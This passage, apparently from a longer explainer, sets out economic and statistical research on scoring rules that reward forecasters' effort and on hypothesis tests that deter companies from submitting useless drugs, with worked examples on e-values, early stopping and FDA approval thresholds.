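n = √( p(1 − p) G″(p) / (2c) )

flips. Suppose the principal uses the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $100, and each flip costs one cent. For a coin that is close to fair, the expert flips about 50 times, and its forecast is typically off by about seven percentage points. To halve the error, the expert has to flip four times as often, and to make that worthwhile the principal has to raise the maximum payment 16-fold, to $1,600. The formula is an approximation that becomes exact as flips become very cheap.

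How many times the expert flips the coin depends on how sharply the value function curves at the expert's belief, so the principal can direct effort by choosing where to offer tickets. To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues require each one to pay the same on average to an expert who knows the coin's bias exactly, and nothing on average to an expert who never flips it. For each way of measuring error, they find a single best rule, which is strictly proper.

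If the principal wants to minimise the average error, the best rule has most of its tickets priced near 0 and 1, where they add little to the average payment. Like the logarithmic rule, it has an unlimited penalty for a confident forecast that proves wrong, so it can't satisfy limited liability. If she cares almost only about the largest errors, the best rule has most of its tickets priced near 50%, because the results of flips vary most when a coin is close to fair. Its penalties are finite, so she could add a constant to keep every payment above zero.

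### Several questions under one budget

Suppose a teacher asks a student to assess an essay on ten criteria and gives a single grade for the assessment, with each criterion counting for a tenth. The essay is equally likely to meet or fail each criterion, and a careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing which. Reading the essay carefully then raises the student's expected grade by only 5% of the maximum.

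The teacher could instead grade the student only on the criterion they are surest about. A careful reader has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer, and then expects full marks instead of half marks, so reading raises the expected grade by about 33% of the maximum. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive. The drawback, similar to that of the V-shaped rule, is that the student has no reason to report carefully on the other nine criteria.

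This method relies on the student learning about everything from one reading. If each question needs separate work, a student could stop after finding one answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. It shows that, for a single question with two equally likely answers, the maximum payment must be at least twice the cost of the work divided by the chance that the work reveals the answer. If the work costs $10 and succeeds half the time, the rule pays $40 for a correct answer, $20 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

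With many questions, the principal has to decide which ones are worth paying for. Hartline and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. They propose two simpler rules. The first adds up the scores for all the questions and keeps the total between zero and the budget. It works well when each question takes little effort relative to the chance of answering it, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The second pays the full prize if the student gets enough answers right and none wrong. It suits questions that the student can seldom answer.

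The better of these two rules always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. This proves that simple rules can't be arbitrarily bad, but the guarantee is far too weak to help a teacher choose one. A more useful result is that with 11 times the budget, the first rule achieves at least as much as the teacher could if she saw which questions the student had worked on.

### Research that takes time

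An analyst who examines a company's accounts before a takeover may search for months without finding anything. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) ask how to keep such a forecaster searching for as long as possible. The reward in their model is something of fixed value, such as an endorsement that helps the forecaster's reputation. The report and the outcome determine the chance of receiving it, as in a binarized scoring rule.

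A forecaster's belief can change even when the search finds nothing. Suppose an analyst first thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of failing, then lowers this to 30% after a month of finding no warning signs. Under a simple bet, the analyst gains nothing from further research that could only move the belief to 45% or 15%, because the analyst would bet on success either way. A rule that gives the strongest incentive at the start may therefore fail to keep the analyst working.

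One solution is to change the rewards over time, but the principal cannot see when the analyst works or finds something. If later reports earned more, the analyst could stop working, wait and then claim to have found something. Li and Libgober show that the rewards available to an analyst who has found nothing should never rise over time.

They also identify three cases in which the principal doesn't need to vary the rewards over time and can ask for a single report at the end. These are when finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged, when any discovery settles the question, and when there is only one kind of discovery to make. Outside these cases, changing the rewards over time can sometimes keep the analyst working longer. Even when a single final report is enough, the best rule may need more than the two options of a V-shaped rule. It may include a cautious option that gives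 the analyst some chance of the reward even if the prediction is wrong.

### Research by a risk-averse agent

When the principal pays in money, the agent's attitude to risk affects how much research it will do. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* analyzes this effect for agents with exponential utility. With an even prior, the simple bet still gives the strongest incentive for research, however risk-averse the agent is.

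Suppose the bet pays $100 and the study again moves the belief from 50% to 80% or 20%. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to $30 for the study. An agent with θ = 0.007 per dollar would pay up to $32, because the study makes the prize more certain as well as more likely. But an agent with θ = 0.023, the level of risk aversion in the earlier examples, would pay only up to $29.

Raising the prize has little effect on this last agent (θ = 0.023). With a $1,000 prize, a risk-neutral agent would pay up to $300 for the study, but this agent would pay only about $40, and no larger prize would get it to pay more. It worries so much about the 20% chance of winning nothing that the size of the prize matters little to it. Since no other scoring rule gives a stronger incentive here, the principal cannot get this agent to run the $300 study.

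With an uneven prior, the best rule depends on how risk-averse the agent is. For the event with a 10% chance, if payments can't exceed $100, the best rule for the agent with θ = 0.023 offers two bets. A bet against the event pays $100 if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. A bet on the event pays $100 if it happens and about $70 if it does not. This agent would spend up to $22 on the study, because the study helps it avoid the one case in which it receives nothing. A risk-neutral agent would spend up to $8 under its own best rule.

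But the principal pays the risk-averse agent about $95 on average, compared with $18 for the risk-neutral one. The model limits only the highest payment, so the average payment doesn't affect the choice of rule. A principal who wanted to lower her average cost would need a different rule.

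## How does paying for a passed test keep out bad proposals?

A company whose drug is useless can win approval only by luck, and it has to pay for the trial before it sees the result. A regulator can therefore deter it by setting a test that useless drugs pass too rarely to justify the cost of the trial. In Tetenov's game, the regulator commits to a test, and a company that knows whether its drug works then decides whether to pay C for a trial. If it declines, both sides get nothing. If it runs the trial and the data pass, it earns R from approval, for a net gain of R − C. If the data fail, it loses C.

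Let α be the level of the test, which is the chance that a useless drug passes. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to gain αR − C from a trial, so it stays out when

α < C/R.

In the running example, C/R is $10 million divided by $100 million, or 10%. A useless drug passes the regulator's test only 5% of the time, so a company that enters one loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, C/R falls to 1%. With the same 5% test, the company now receives $50 million on average and gains $40 million after paying for the $10 million trial, so every company with a useless drug wants a trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for each working one, an average of 1 useless drug passes for every 0.8 working ones, and 56% of approved drugs are useless. Bates and colleagues point out that a stricter test, which a useless drug passes only 0.5% of the time, would make trials of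 useless drugs unprofitable again.

In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) describes a deterrent test as a way to get proponents to act on what they know, rather than a way to work out the truth from the data. If the test deters every company with a useless drug, all approved drugs work, even if its significance level is as lax as 9%.

### Repeated trials and multiple hypotheses

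With the 5% test and a $100 million reward, a company that repeats the trial of a useless drug should still expect to lose money. If it is prepared to run up to ten trials, it has a 40% chance of passing one, but each trial costs $10 million and brings in $5 million on average. The company would run about eight trials on average before passing or giving up, and would expect to lose about $40 million.

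This protection fails if one payment buys several chances. Suppose a single $10 million trial tests a drug in three groups of patients, and approval for each group is worth $100 million. At a level of 5% per group, a useless drug earns $15 million on average, which more than covers the trial. Viviano and colleagues show that the level for each hypothesis should be

C / (R × number of hypotheses),

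or 3.3% in this case. When extra hypotheses cost nothing to test, this is the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment that divides the level by the number of tests. When each extra hypothesis adds $10 million to the cost, C grows in step with the number of hypotheses and no correction is needed. Viviano and colleagues estimate that drug trials fall between these cases. If 5% is the right level for one hypothesis, they calculate 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, compared with about 2.5% and 1.7% under Bonferroni.

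### How strict should the test be?

Any level below C/R keeps useless drugs out, and so does refusing every application. Tetenov's argument for setting the level at C/R itself starts with a regulator that has no idea what share of potential proposals is bad. It judges each rule by the worst result the rule could produce, which economists call the *maximin* criterion. The best worst case is zero, because the regulator can never gain from a bad proposal. Every deterrent test achieves this, and a test at C/R approves the most good drugs while doing so. (At exactly C/R, a company with a useless drug breaks even, and the argument assumes that it stays out.)

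If companies ran trials regardless of their chances, a regulator following the maximin criterion would refuse every drug, since any test sometimes passes a bad one. Such a cautious regulator can approve drugs only because companies consider their chances before choosing whether to run a trial.

The table shows the rule applied to three markets, assuming that trial results follow a bell curve and that, as before, a working drug passes a 5% test 80% of the time.

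| Value of approval | Average profit from a useless drug under a 5% test | C/R | Chance that a working drug passes at level C/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$5 million | 10% | 89% |
| $200 million | $0 | 5% | 80% |
| $1 billion | $40 million | 1% | 56% |

The 5% test is needlessly strict for the small market and turns away working drugs. In the large market, a test strict enough to deter bad proposals lowers a working drug's chance of passing from 80% to 56%. The company can restore the 80% chance by enrolling about 60% more patients, which it would gladly pay for with $1 billion at stake.

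A regulator that could reliably estimate the mix of proposals would choose a looser test than C/R. Tetenov proves this for drugs whose quality varies continuously from harmful to beneficial. Loosening the test slightly attracts only companies whose drugs are slightly harmful, and raises every good drug's chance of approval. As the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the regulator's best test approaches C/R. The running example has no slightly harmful drugs, so loosening the test beyond 10% would attract all the useless ones at once.

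In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study a regulator that balances wrongly approved drugs against wrongly rejected ones while anticipating who will apply. This is a more natural goal than avoiding the worst case, but the regulator needs to know more to pursue it. Tetenov notes that the regulator never sees the proposals a deterrent keeps out, so it can't easily learn how many there are. Bates and colleagues add that companies have a seemingly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates they could bring back if bluffing were profitable.

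Real companies are seldom certain about their drugs. Tetenov shows that a test at level C/R still protects the regulator from uncertain companies if the data follow a bell curve and profits do not rise at an increasing rate with the drug's quality. Without the second condition, this protection can fail. In his counterexample, approval earns a company nothing if its drug is harmful, 1 if it is useless and 10 if it is excellent. A trial costs 0.5, so the test's level is 50%. A company that gives its drug a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent expects to gain 0.34 from a trial, because the rare success is very profitable. The regulator expects to lose 0.06, because most of these drugs are harmful and some pass.

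The rule also has the odd effect of allowing a more lenient test for companies that choose to spend more on a trial. If a company spends $50 million to win $100 million, the test could pass half of all useless drugs and the company would still have no reason to submit one it knew was useless. The regulator could even require a $95 million trial and approve 94% of useless drugs. A company with a useless drug would lose $1 million on average, while one with a working drug would almost certainly pass and keep about $5 million. The trial would then serve mainly as a non-refundable deposit. The regulator in Tetenov's model prefers this arrangement because the regulator gives no weight to the money companies waste, but an actual government probably should.

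### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Under a pass-or-fail test, a drug that barely passes gets the same approval as one with overwhelming evidence. Under the contracts of Bates and colleagues, stronger evidence can raise the limit on what a company may earn. A company that picks the reward function f from the regulator's menu and obtains data Z may earn up to f(Z).

We can use *e-values* to find out which reward functions deter bluffing. An e-value is a nonnegative function of the data whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the null is true. It can be read as the payout on a $1 bet against the null. Suppose the null is that a drug is useless. If that is true, the bet returns at most $1 on average, so a large payout is evidence that the drug works. A useless drug has at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

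Call an agent whose product does not work a *null agent*. Bates and colleagues show that a contract leaves every null agent without an expected profit exactly when each reward on the menu, divided by C, is an e-value. The proof takes two lines:

- A null agent's expected profit is E₀[f(Z)] − C, where E₀ is the average over the data that a useless product generates.
- This is zero or less exactly when E₀[f(Z)/C] ≤ 1, which is the definition of an e-value, since f(Z)/C is never negative.

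If a useless product could generate data in several ways, for instance with more or less noise, the inequality has to hold for each of them.

The regulator can offer any set of rewards and still deter companies with useless drugs, as long as such a company would collect no more on average than its trial costs. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator offers $600 million for a p-value of 0.01 or less and $100 million for a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. A company with a useless drug has a 1% chance of the first reward and a 4% chance of the second, so it would collect $6 million plus $4 million on average, which is exactly what the trial costs.

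A fixed prize is the special case with one reward. A useless drug wins a prize R with probability α, so the contract deters null agents when αR ≤ C, or

R ≤ C/α.

This is Tetenov's rule, solved for the reward instead of the significance level. If a trial costs $10 million, the prize can be up to $200 million with a 5% test and up to $2 billion with a 0.5% test.

The regulator does not need to know how risk-averse the company is, provided that it isn't risk-seeking. A risk-averse company values a gamble at no more than its average payoff, so a contract that deters a risk-neutral null agent deters a risk-averse one too. But the contract may also deter some risk-averse companies with working drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses how such companies respond to a fixed threshold.

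Who pays for the trial matters more. If a public grant covers half of the $10 million, the company risks only $5 million, and the regulator's budget for rewards falls by half. Governments sometimes change these amounts on purpose. Tetenov's example is the US Orphan Drug Act, which in effect lowered the cost of trials for rare-disease drugs and raised the value of approval. Both changes encourage companies to run trials even if the conventional test levels stay the same, but they also lower C/R, which weakens the deterrent against useless drugs.

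### Why offer the largest menu?

Many menus deter null agents, and Bates and colleagues recommend the largest one, which contains every reward function that satisfies the budget. They first give a maximin argument like Tetenov's. If any reward on the menu is profitable for a null agent, the principal loses money or welfare when nearly all potential agents are null. If none is, the principal's worst-case payoff is zero. A principal who knows nothing about the mix of agents should therefore offer only rewards that satisfy the budget.

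An empty menu also has a worst case of zero, so this alone isn't a reason to offer a large one. But adding another permitted reward never attracts null agents, and it may attract agents with working products, who can then choose the reward that suits them best. If the principal's benefit from a working product rises linearly with the size of the licence, the largest menu is the best deterrent menu, whatever the mix of agents.

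The straight-line assumption is only roughly right for drugs. Bates and colleagues reason that a more effective drug, or one that more patients use, is both more profitable and better for public health. But a company can also earn more by charging a higher price, which doesn't help patients. Without this assumption, they prove only that the largest menu attracts the most agents with working products and gives them the largest licences on average. The argument also assumes that agents know whether their products work. Bates and colleagues regard deterring agents who know their products don't work as a minimum standard, and accept that the best rule for uncertain companies may be stricter.

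The regulator doesn't have to write out the infinite menu, because the company can propose its own reward function. The regulator then only has to check that this function would pay no more than C on average for a useless drug.

A company that can earn at most R from its drug has no use for a larger licence. Its best proposal is to receive R for the results that most favour a working drug over a useless one, and nothing for the rest. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the test with the most power at a given level. The budget limits the level of the company's test to C/R, so the company chooses Tetenov's test on its own. In the example, a company with a $100 million market proposes a test at the 10% level, and one with a $1 billion market proposes a test at the 1% level.

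Unlike Tetenov's rule, the menu doesn't require the regulator to know R. Under Tetenov's rule, a company with a $1 billion drug would like the regulator to think the drug is worth $100 million, because the company would then face a 10% test. Under the menu, a company that chooses the 10% test gets a licence that caps its profits at $100 million. This works only if the regulator can enforce the cap.

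### Trials that can stop early

So far the company has run one trial of a fixed size, but in practice companies often look at the results as they come in. A company that checked after every patient and stopped as soon as an ordinary p-value fell below 0.05 would get far more than 5% of its useless drugs through the test.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) solves this with *e-processes*. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains an e-value no matter when the company decides to stop.

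For example, suppose a trial pairs patients and gives one in each pair the drug and the other a placebo. If the drug is useless, each has an even chance of doing better. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 whenever the patient on the drug does better, and by 0.6 whenever the other patient does. For a useless drug, the average multiplier is 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler can't go into debt, no rule for when to stop playing makes a fair game profitable on average.

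If the company pays C at the start and receives C times the evidence when it stops, a null agent can't expect a profit, no matter how it decides when to stop. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the company is paid only at the end, every contract that deters null agents has this form, meaning that the reward divided by C must be an e-process.

A regulator may want to reward promising results before the trial ends, for instance by opening part of the market early. It can't take back profits the company has earned, so the total reward can only rise. Paying C times the highest evidence so far would be too generous, because even a useless drug can look effective for a while by chance.

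Chugg and colleagues limit this problem with *Ville's inequality*, which states that a useless drug's evidence has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a level a. A payment of r dollars when the evidence first reaches a therefore costs at most r/a on average if the drug is useless. If the regulator promises payments r₁, r₂ and so on at evidence levels a₁, a₂ and so on, the contract deters null agents as long as

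r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

The table compares two schedules with milestones at evidence levels of 2, 4 and 8, scaled to a $10 million trial. One spends 80% of the budget on the first milestone, and the other 80% on the last.

| Evidence reaches | Highest chance for a useless drug | Payment, early schedule | Payment, late schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $16 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 1/4 | $4 million | $4 million |
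| 8 | 1/8 | $8 million | $64 million |
| Total for reaching all three | | $28 million | $70 million |

Under the late schedule, an agent with a useless drug receives at most 2/2 + 4/4 + 64/8 = $10 million on average. Under the early schedule, the maximum is 16/2 + 4/4 + 8/8, also $10 million. This limit applies to the payments combined. Payments of $20 million, $40 million and $80 million would each be safe alone, but a contract that offered all three could pay the same agent up to $30 million on average.

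In the paired trial, a drug that beats the placebo 70% of the time eventually reaches every milestone, and takes between 25 and 30 pairs on average to reach the last. The late schedule is therefore worth much more to a patient company with a good drug, though the early one might suit a company that needs cash soon.

A single milestone at an evidence level of 20 can support a payment of $200 million, the same as a fixed prize with a 5% test. Unlike the fixed prize, the milestone lets the company check the results as often as it likes. But the company loses some statistical power, because reaching an evidence level of 20 usually takes more data than passing a 5% test once.

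These contracts treat C as a single payment at the start. Bates and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed maximum number of stages, in which the company pays for each stage separately and can withdraw part of its licence or stake it on the next stage. In their simulation of a trial with up to five stages, the company usually stopped before the fifth. It spent less than a company that paid for all five stages at once and reached its maximum profit almost as reliably.

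### Deterrence without honest claims

A contract can keep out every null agent and still give the remaining agents a reason to exaggerate. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows this with the likelihood ratio, a familiar e-value that measures how much more likely the data would be if the drug had the effect the company claims than if it had no effect.

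Suppose the trial produces an estimate x, which follows a bell curve around the true effect μ with a standard deviation of 1. The company claims an effect m before the trial and receives C times the likelihood ratio,

C × exp(mx − m²/2).

The average reward is C × exp(mμ). For a useless drug, μ is zero and the average reward is C whatever the company claims, so it gains nothing by claiming that the drug works. If μ is positive, the average reward keeps rising with the claim. The table shows the rewards for a $10 million trial of a drug whose true effect is 1.

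| Claimed effect | Average reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | $27 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $74 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $201 million | $2 million |

A company that claims 3 usually loses most of its $10 million, but if it is risk-neutral, the occasional enormous reward more than makes up for this. A company maximizing the average logarithm of its reward would tell the truth, because the average of mx − m²/2 is highest at m = μ. Statisticians often choose e-values by this logarithmic standard, so an e-value that is excellent for testing can still be a poor way to elicit a claim.

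If the company also reports how noisy its data are, the contract can fail to deter companies with useless drugs. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.5, but the company reports 1 and claims an effect of 1. Chance results then look like stronger evidence than they are, and a company with a useless drug earns about $19 million on average from a $10 million trial. To prevent this, every reward on the menu must keep the average payment for a useless drug within the budget at every possible noise level, including those that contradict the company's report.

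The principal can't learn the size of the effect from the largest menu either. When results follow a bell curve with a known spread, the most powerful test at a given significance level is the same for every positive effect. Companies with a barely effective drug and a highly effective one therefore propose the same test if their costs and markets are the same. To get them to choose differently, the principal has to restrict the menu, as Ramdas does for the size of an effect and Shi and colleagues do for the probability that a product works.

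## What does the decision to take a test reveal?

When a regulator offers one test on fixed terms, it learns only whether the company accepts. In the running example, a company with belief w expects to make 75w − 5 million dollars from a trial. It enters if this is at least zero, so w must be at least 1/15, or about 6.7%. If the company enters, the regulator learns that its belief is at least this high, but not how much higher. A company that gives its drug a 7% chance of working and one that gives it a 95% chance both pay $10 million for the same trial.

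In general, a risk-neutral company enters when it thinks its chance of passing is at least C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. With a test at level α, the cutoff is

w ≥ (C/R − α) / (power − α).

How much the regulator learns from a company's decision to enter depends on the terms of the contract. If approval were worth only $20 million, a company would need a 50% chance of passing to break even, so the regulator could infer from entry that w was at least 60%. If approval were worth $1 billion, even companies with useless drugs would enter, so the regulator would learn nothing.

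### A limit on useless approvals

Knowing that a belief is above 6.7% may not seem like much, but it becomes useful once the drug has also passed the test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, use it to limit the chance that an approved drug is useless. The regulator doesn't need its own estimate of how many drugs work. The argument has two steps:

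- A company enters only if it thinks its drug has at least a C/R chance of passing, which is 10% in the running example.
- The chance that a drug is useless and passes anyway is at most α, which is 5%.

Useless drugs therefore account for at most 5 of every 10 percentage points of the chance of passing. In general,

chance that an approved drug is useless ≤ α × R/C.

Statisticians call the quantity on the left the Bayes false discovery rate. A regulator that wants to keep it below 25% can set the test level at a quarter of C/R, or 2.5% in the example.

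The limit has to hold even for the least confident company that would enter. If a company with w = 1/15 passes the test, its drug still has a 46.7% chance of being useless, compared with 5.9% for a company with w = 0.5.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* tightens the limit by also using the power of the test. In the running example, this lowers the limit from 50% to 46.7%. A regulator that doesn't know the power can assume that working drugs always pass, which gives a limit of 47.4%. The paper proves that the limit can't be lowered further without knowing more about the mix of companies. In one simulation, almost all the entrants at each of 20 test levels are companies that have only just become willing to enter, and the actual rate is always within 0.2 percentage points of the limit.

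### Companies that are wrong about their drugs

This argument assumes that the company's belief is sound, but an overconfident company might enter with a drug that has almost no chance. Bates and colleagues therefore give a second version that does not involve beliefs and assumes only that the entrants, taken together, do not lose money on average.

Suppose companies run 1,000 trials at $10 million each, and each approval is worth $100 million. They need 100 approvals to recover the $10 billion. If the test passes 5% of useless drugs, at most 50 useless drugs will pass on average, so at least half of the 100 approved drugs must work. If all 1,000 drugs were useless, about 50 would pass and the companies would lose about $5 billion.

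Bates and colleagues argue that drug companies make their money mainly by selling approved drugs, so they would go out of business if their trials systematically lost money. This is persuasive for drugs with similar costs and rewards, but less so for a whole industry. A single drug worth $10 billion would pay for all 1,000 trials, and about 50 useless drugs could pass their trials too. The industry could therefore be profitable overall even if companies did not choose their less valuable drugs carefully.

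### How far the limit can be from the truth

Bates and colleagues illustrate the limit with a trial that costs 1 and an approval worth 100. In their simulation, 1% of companies are promising, each with an 80% chance that its drug works. The rest know that their drugs are useless. The trial is noisy because a working drug shifts the result by only one standard deviation. The table shows what this set-up implies at four test levels.

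| Test level | Who enters | Approved drugs that are useless | Limit from α × R/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Promising companies | 1.3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | Promising companies | 2.1% | 50% |
| 0.9% | Promising companies | 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | All companies | 93% | 100% |

At a level of 0.9%, the limit on the share of approved drugs that are useless is 90%, although the actual share is below 3%. At 1%, which equals C/R, companies with useless drugs no longer lose money by running trials, and the actual share jumps to 93%.

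A regulator that knew these proportions could safely choose a level just below 1%. Without that knowledge, it would have to account for companies with beliefs between the two extremes, which would enter at lower levels. The limit protects the regulator against any such mix, but it may make the test much stricter than necessary.

### Companies that dislike or enjoy risk

A risk-averse company needs a better chance of passing than a risk-neutral one before it will pay for a trial, so its entry reveals more confidence. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* analyzes this effect for companies that maximize the expected utility of their wealth. In some of its examples, a company with wealth of 20 can pay 10 for a trial and earn 100 from approval. This cost and reward, in millions of dollars, are the same as in the running example. The table applies the paper's utility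 functions to the running example's test.

| Company | Chance of passing it needs | Lowest belief w that enters | Most approved drugs that can be useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 7% | 47% |
| Slightly risk-averse | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Highly risk-averse | 22% | 23% | 18% |

If the reward is also uncertain, a risk-averse company needs still more confidence to enter.

The simple limit α × R/C still holds for risk-averse companies, so a regulator can use it without knowing how cautious they are. To benefit from the lower figures in the table, the regulator has to estimate their risk aversion. If it treats highly risk-averse companies as risk-neutral, it may set a test so strict that none of them takes it. If it overestimates their caution, the test may let through more useless drugs than the regulator intended.

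For companies that enjoy risk, the limit can fail completely. Suppose a company has $20 million and values wealth by its square, so that doubling its wealth makes it four times as well off. It would pay for the trial even if its chance of passing were only 2.5%. A useless drug passes 5% of the time, so this company would enter whatever it believed about its drug.

### Companies that choose the size of the trial

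Real companies also decide how many patients to enrol. In the model of Hossain and colleagues, a company knows how effective its drug is and pays a fixed cost plus an amount for each patient. Enrolling more patients makes the result more precise, which helps a drug that is better than the existing treatment and hurts one that is worse. A company with a worse drug depends on luck, so if it runs a trial at all, it runs the smallest one the regulator allows.

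We can therefore learn more from the size of a trial than from the decision to run one. In this model, a company that pays for more than the minimum number of participants must have a drug that beats the existing treatment. The smallest trial is harder to interpret, because a very effective drug may also need few participants.

This affects which trial cost the regulator should use to set the test. A drug exactly as good as the existing treatment has a chance of passing equal to the test level, whatever the size of the trial, so its maker would choose the cheapest trial. This company breaks even when the level equals the cost of the smallest trial divided by the revenue from approval. As under Tetenov's rule, a test stricter than this only turns away better drugs, so Hossain and colleagues conclude that the regulator's best level is never below the break-even level. It may be higher if the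 regulator is willing to approve some bad drugs to gain more good ones.

They also find that a regulator can be misled if it looks only at the drugs that enter trials. Loosening the test attracts companies whose drugs are only slightly better than existing treatments, and these drugs often fail. The failure rate among effective drugs in trials can therefore rise even as a larger number of effective drugs reach patients.

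### What the limit implies for US drug approval

Bates and colleagues apply their limit to two simplified versions of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules. They assume Phase III trials cost $50 million in total, and consider drugs that would be worth between $1 billion and $100 billion if approved.

The first version requires two successful trials, each with a p-value below 0.05. These tests are usually two-sided and count unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones, so a useless drug appears better only 2.5% of the time. It passes both trials with probability 0.025², or 0.0625%. The second version requires one trial with a much stricter threshold, which a useless drug passes 0.5% of the time.

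| Rule | Value of approval | Average profit from a useless drug | Most approved drugs that can be useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials | $1 billion | −$49 million | 1.25% |
| Two trials | $10 billion | −$44 million | 12.5% |
| Two trials | $100 billion | $13 million | No limit |
| One stricter trial | $1 billion | −$45 million | 10% |
| One stricter trial | $10 billion | $0 | No limit |
| One stricter trial | $100 billion | $450 million | No limit |

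Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule is too strict for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion and too lenient for the most valuable ones. They recommend a significance level of about C/(4R), which keeps the share of approved drugs that don't work below 25%. The recommended level is 1.25% for a $1 billion drug, which is 20 times the two-trial rule's level. For a $100 billion drug it is 0.0125%, a fifth of the two-trial rule's level.

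The 25% target is a judgement. Bates and colleagues reason that society usually loses more when a regulator rejects a working drug than when it approves a useless one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) look for the approval rule that minimizes the expected loss from both errors.

The two-trial rule is also no longer the FDA's default. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary replaced it with one main trial plus other supporting evidence, such as laboratory findings or results from related drugs (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). BioPharma Dive reports that the agency may still ask for two trials in some cases. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, from 2017, new approvals were already based on one study more often than on any other number.

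The effect on the limit depends on how strict the single trial is. For a $1 billion drug and $50 million in trial costs, a 0.5% level gives the 10% limit in the table, while a 2.5% level gives 50%. If running one trial instead of two also halves the cost, the limits double to 20% and 100%. The supporting evidence might screen out some useless drugs, but the model does not include it.

### Why the recommended levels differ

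Tetenov recommends a level of around 15% for the average Phase III trial, far above the levels that Bates and colleagues suggest. Much of the gap comes from the different costs and rewards they use. The table shows the break-even level C/R for each set of figures.

| Source and type of drug | Cost | Value of approval | C/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetenov, average drug | $119 million | $802 million | 15% |
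| Tetenov, top tenth by sales | $119 million | $4.4 billion | 2.7% |
| Bates and colleagues, range of drugs | $50 million | $1 billion to $100 billion | 5% to 0.05% |
| Hossain and colleagues, cancer drugs | $648 million | $10 billion to $15 billion | 6.5% to 4.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, cardiovascular drugs | $141 million | $3.6 billion | 4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, vaccines | $886 million | $6.9 billion to $36.9 billion | 13% to 2.4% |

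Tetenov had no profit figures for individual drugs, so he used the $802 million that companies spent on average on research and development per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. An earlier study of drug sales had found that this spending and profit were about equal on average. He discounts costs and profits to the start of the trials, since companies pay for trials over two or three years and earn the money back over more than 20. Hossain and colleagues use lifetime revenue, which is larger than profit and so gives a lower level.

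Their costs are also larger because they include research and development as well as trials. The last three rows leave out participant costs, which are about $130,000 per participant for cancer and cardiovascular drugs and $50,000 for vaccines. Including these costs would raise the levels somewhat. Hossain and colleagues find that a 5% level is about right for a drug with typical revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that brings in only $5 billion, they put the break-even level between 10% and 20%, and suggest that a 5% test may keep such drugs off the market even if they work.

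The relevant cost depends on when the company decides. A company about to start Phase III has already paid for the earlier research, so only the remaining cost affects whether it goes ahead. A company looking for a useless drug to bluff with would have to pay for the earlier stages as well. A reviewer quoted by The Cancer Letter made this point about a similar argument on cancer drugs, noting that a completely new drug almost never enters Phase III without a Phase II trial.

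The recommendations also differ because the papers make different assumptions about what companies know. Hossain and colleagues assume that a company knows how effective its drug is, so a test at the break-even level, C/R, admits no bad drugs and the regulator has no reason to go lower. Bates and colleagues allow for companies that are unsure whether their drugs work. At the break-even level, even a company that sees only a 1% chance that its drug works would take the test, and most of the approved drugs could be useless. A regulator that wants a firm limit on approvals of useless drugs therefore has to choose a lower level.

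*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* shows how this changes Tetenov's maximin argument. Suppose the regulator loses as much from approving a useless drug as it gains from approving a working one. The test then protects the regulator in the worst case only if at most half of the approved drugs can be useless. In the running example, a test at the 5% level meets this standard, but one at Tetenov's 10% level does not. Tetenov's result for uncertain companies assumes that the regulator's gain or loss grows with the size of the drug's effect.

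### Do useless drugs earn full revenue?

The simple limit assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a working one once the regulator approves it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that it may earn less, because insurers may refuse to pay for it, patients may sue and the company's reputation may suffer. If a useless drug earned only $25 million in the running example, a company would enter only if it believed its drug had at least an 11% chance of working, and at most a third of approved drugs could be useless.

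*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* applies this idea to the FDA, assuming that a trial costs $200 million, a useless drug earns at most $800 million in revenue, and a working drug is worth $25 billion. With a test at the 0.5% level, the limit on the share of approved drugs that are useless falls from 62.5% to 38.8% if companies are risk-neutral. It is 22.9% if they are highly risk-averse and have $5 billion in wealth.

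Low revenue for useless drugs does not solve the problem if working drugs are valuable enough. Suppose a working drug is worth $50 billion and the test level is 5%. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to collect only $40 million from a trial that costs $200 million, so it doesn't run the trial. But a company that gives its drug a 0.4% chance of working may run it, because the rare success would pay for many failures. The limit in this case is 94%.

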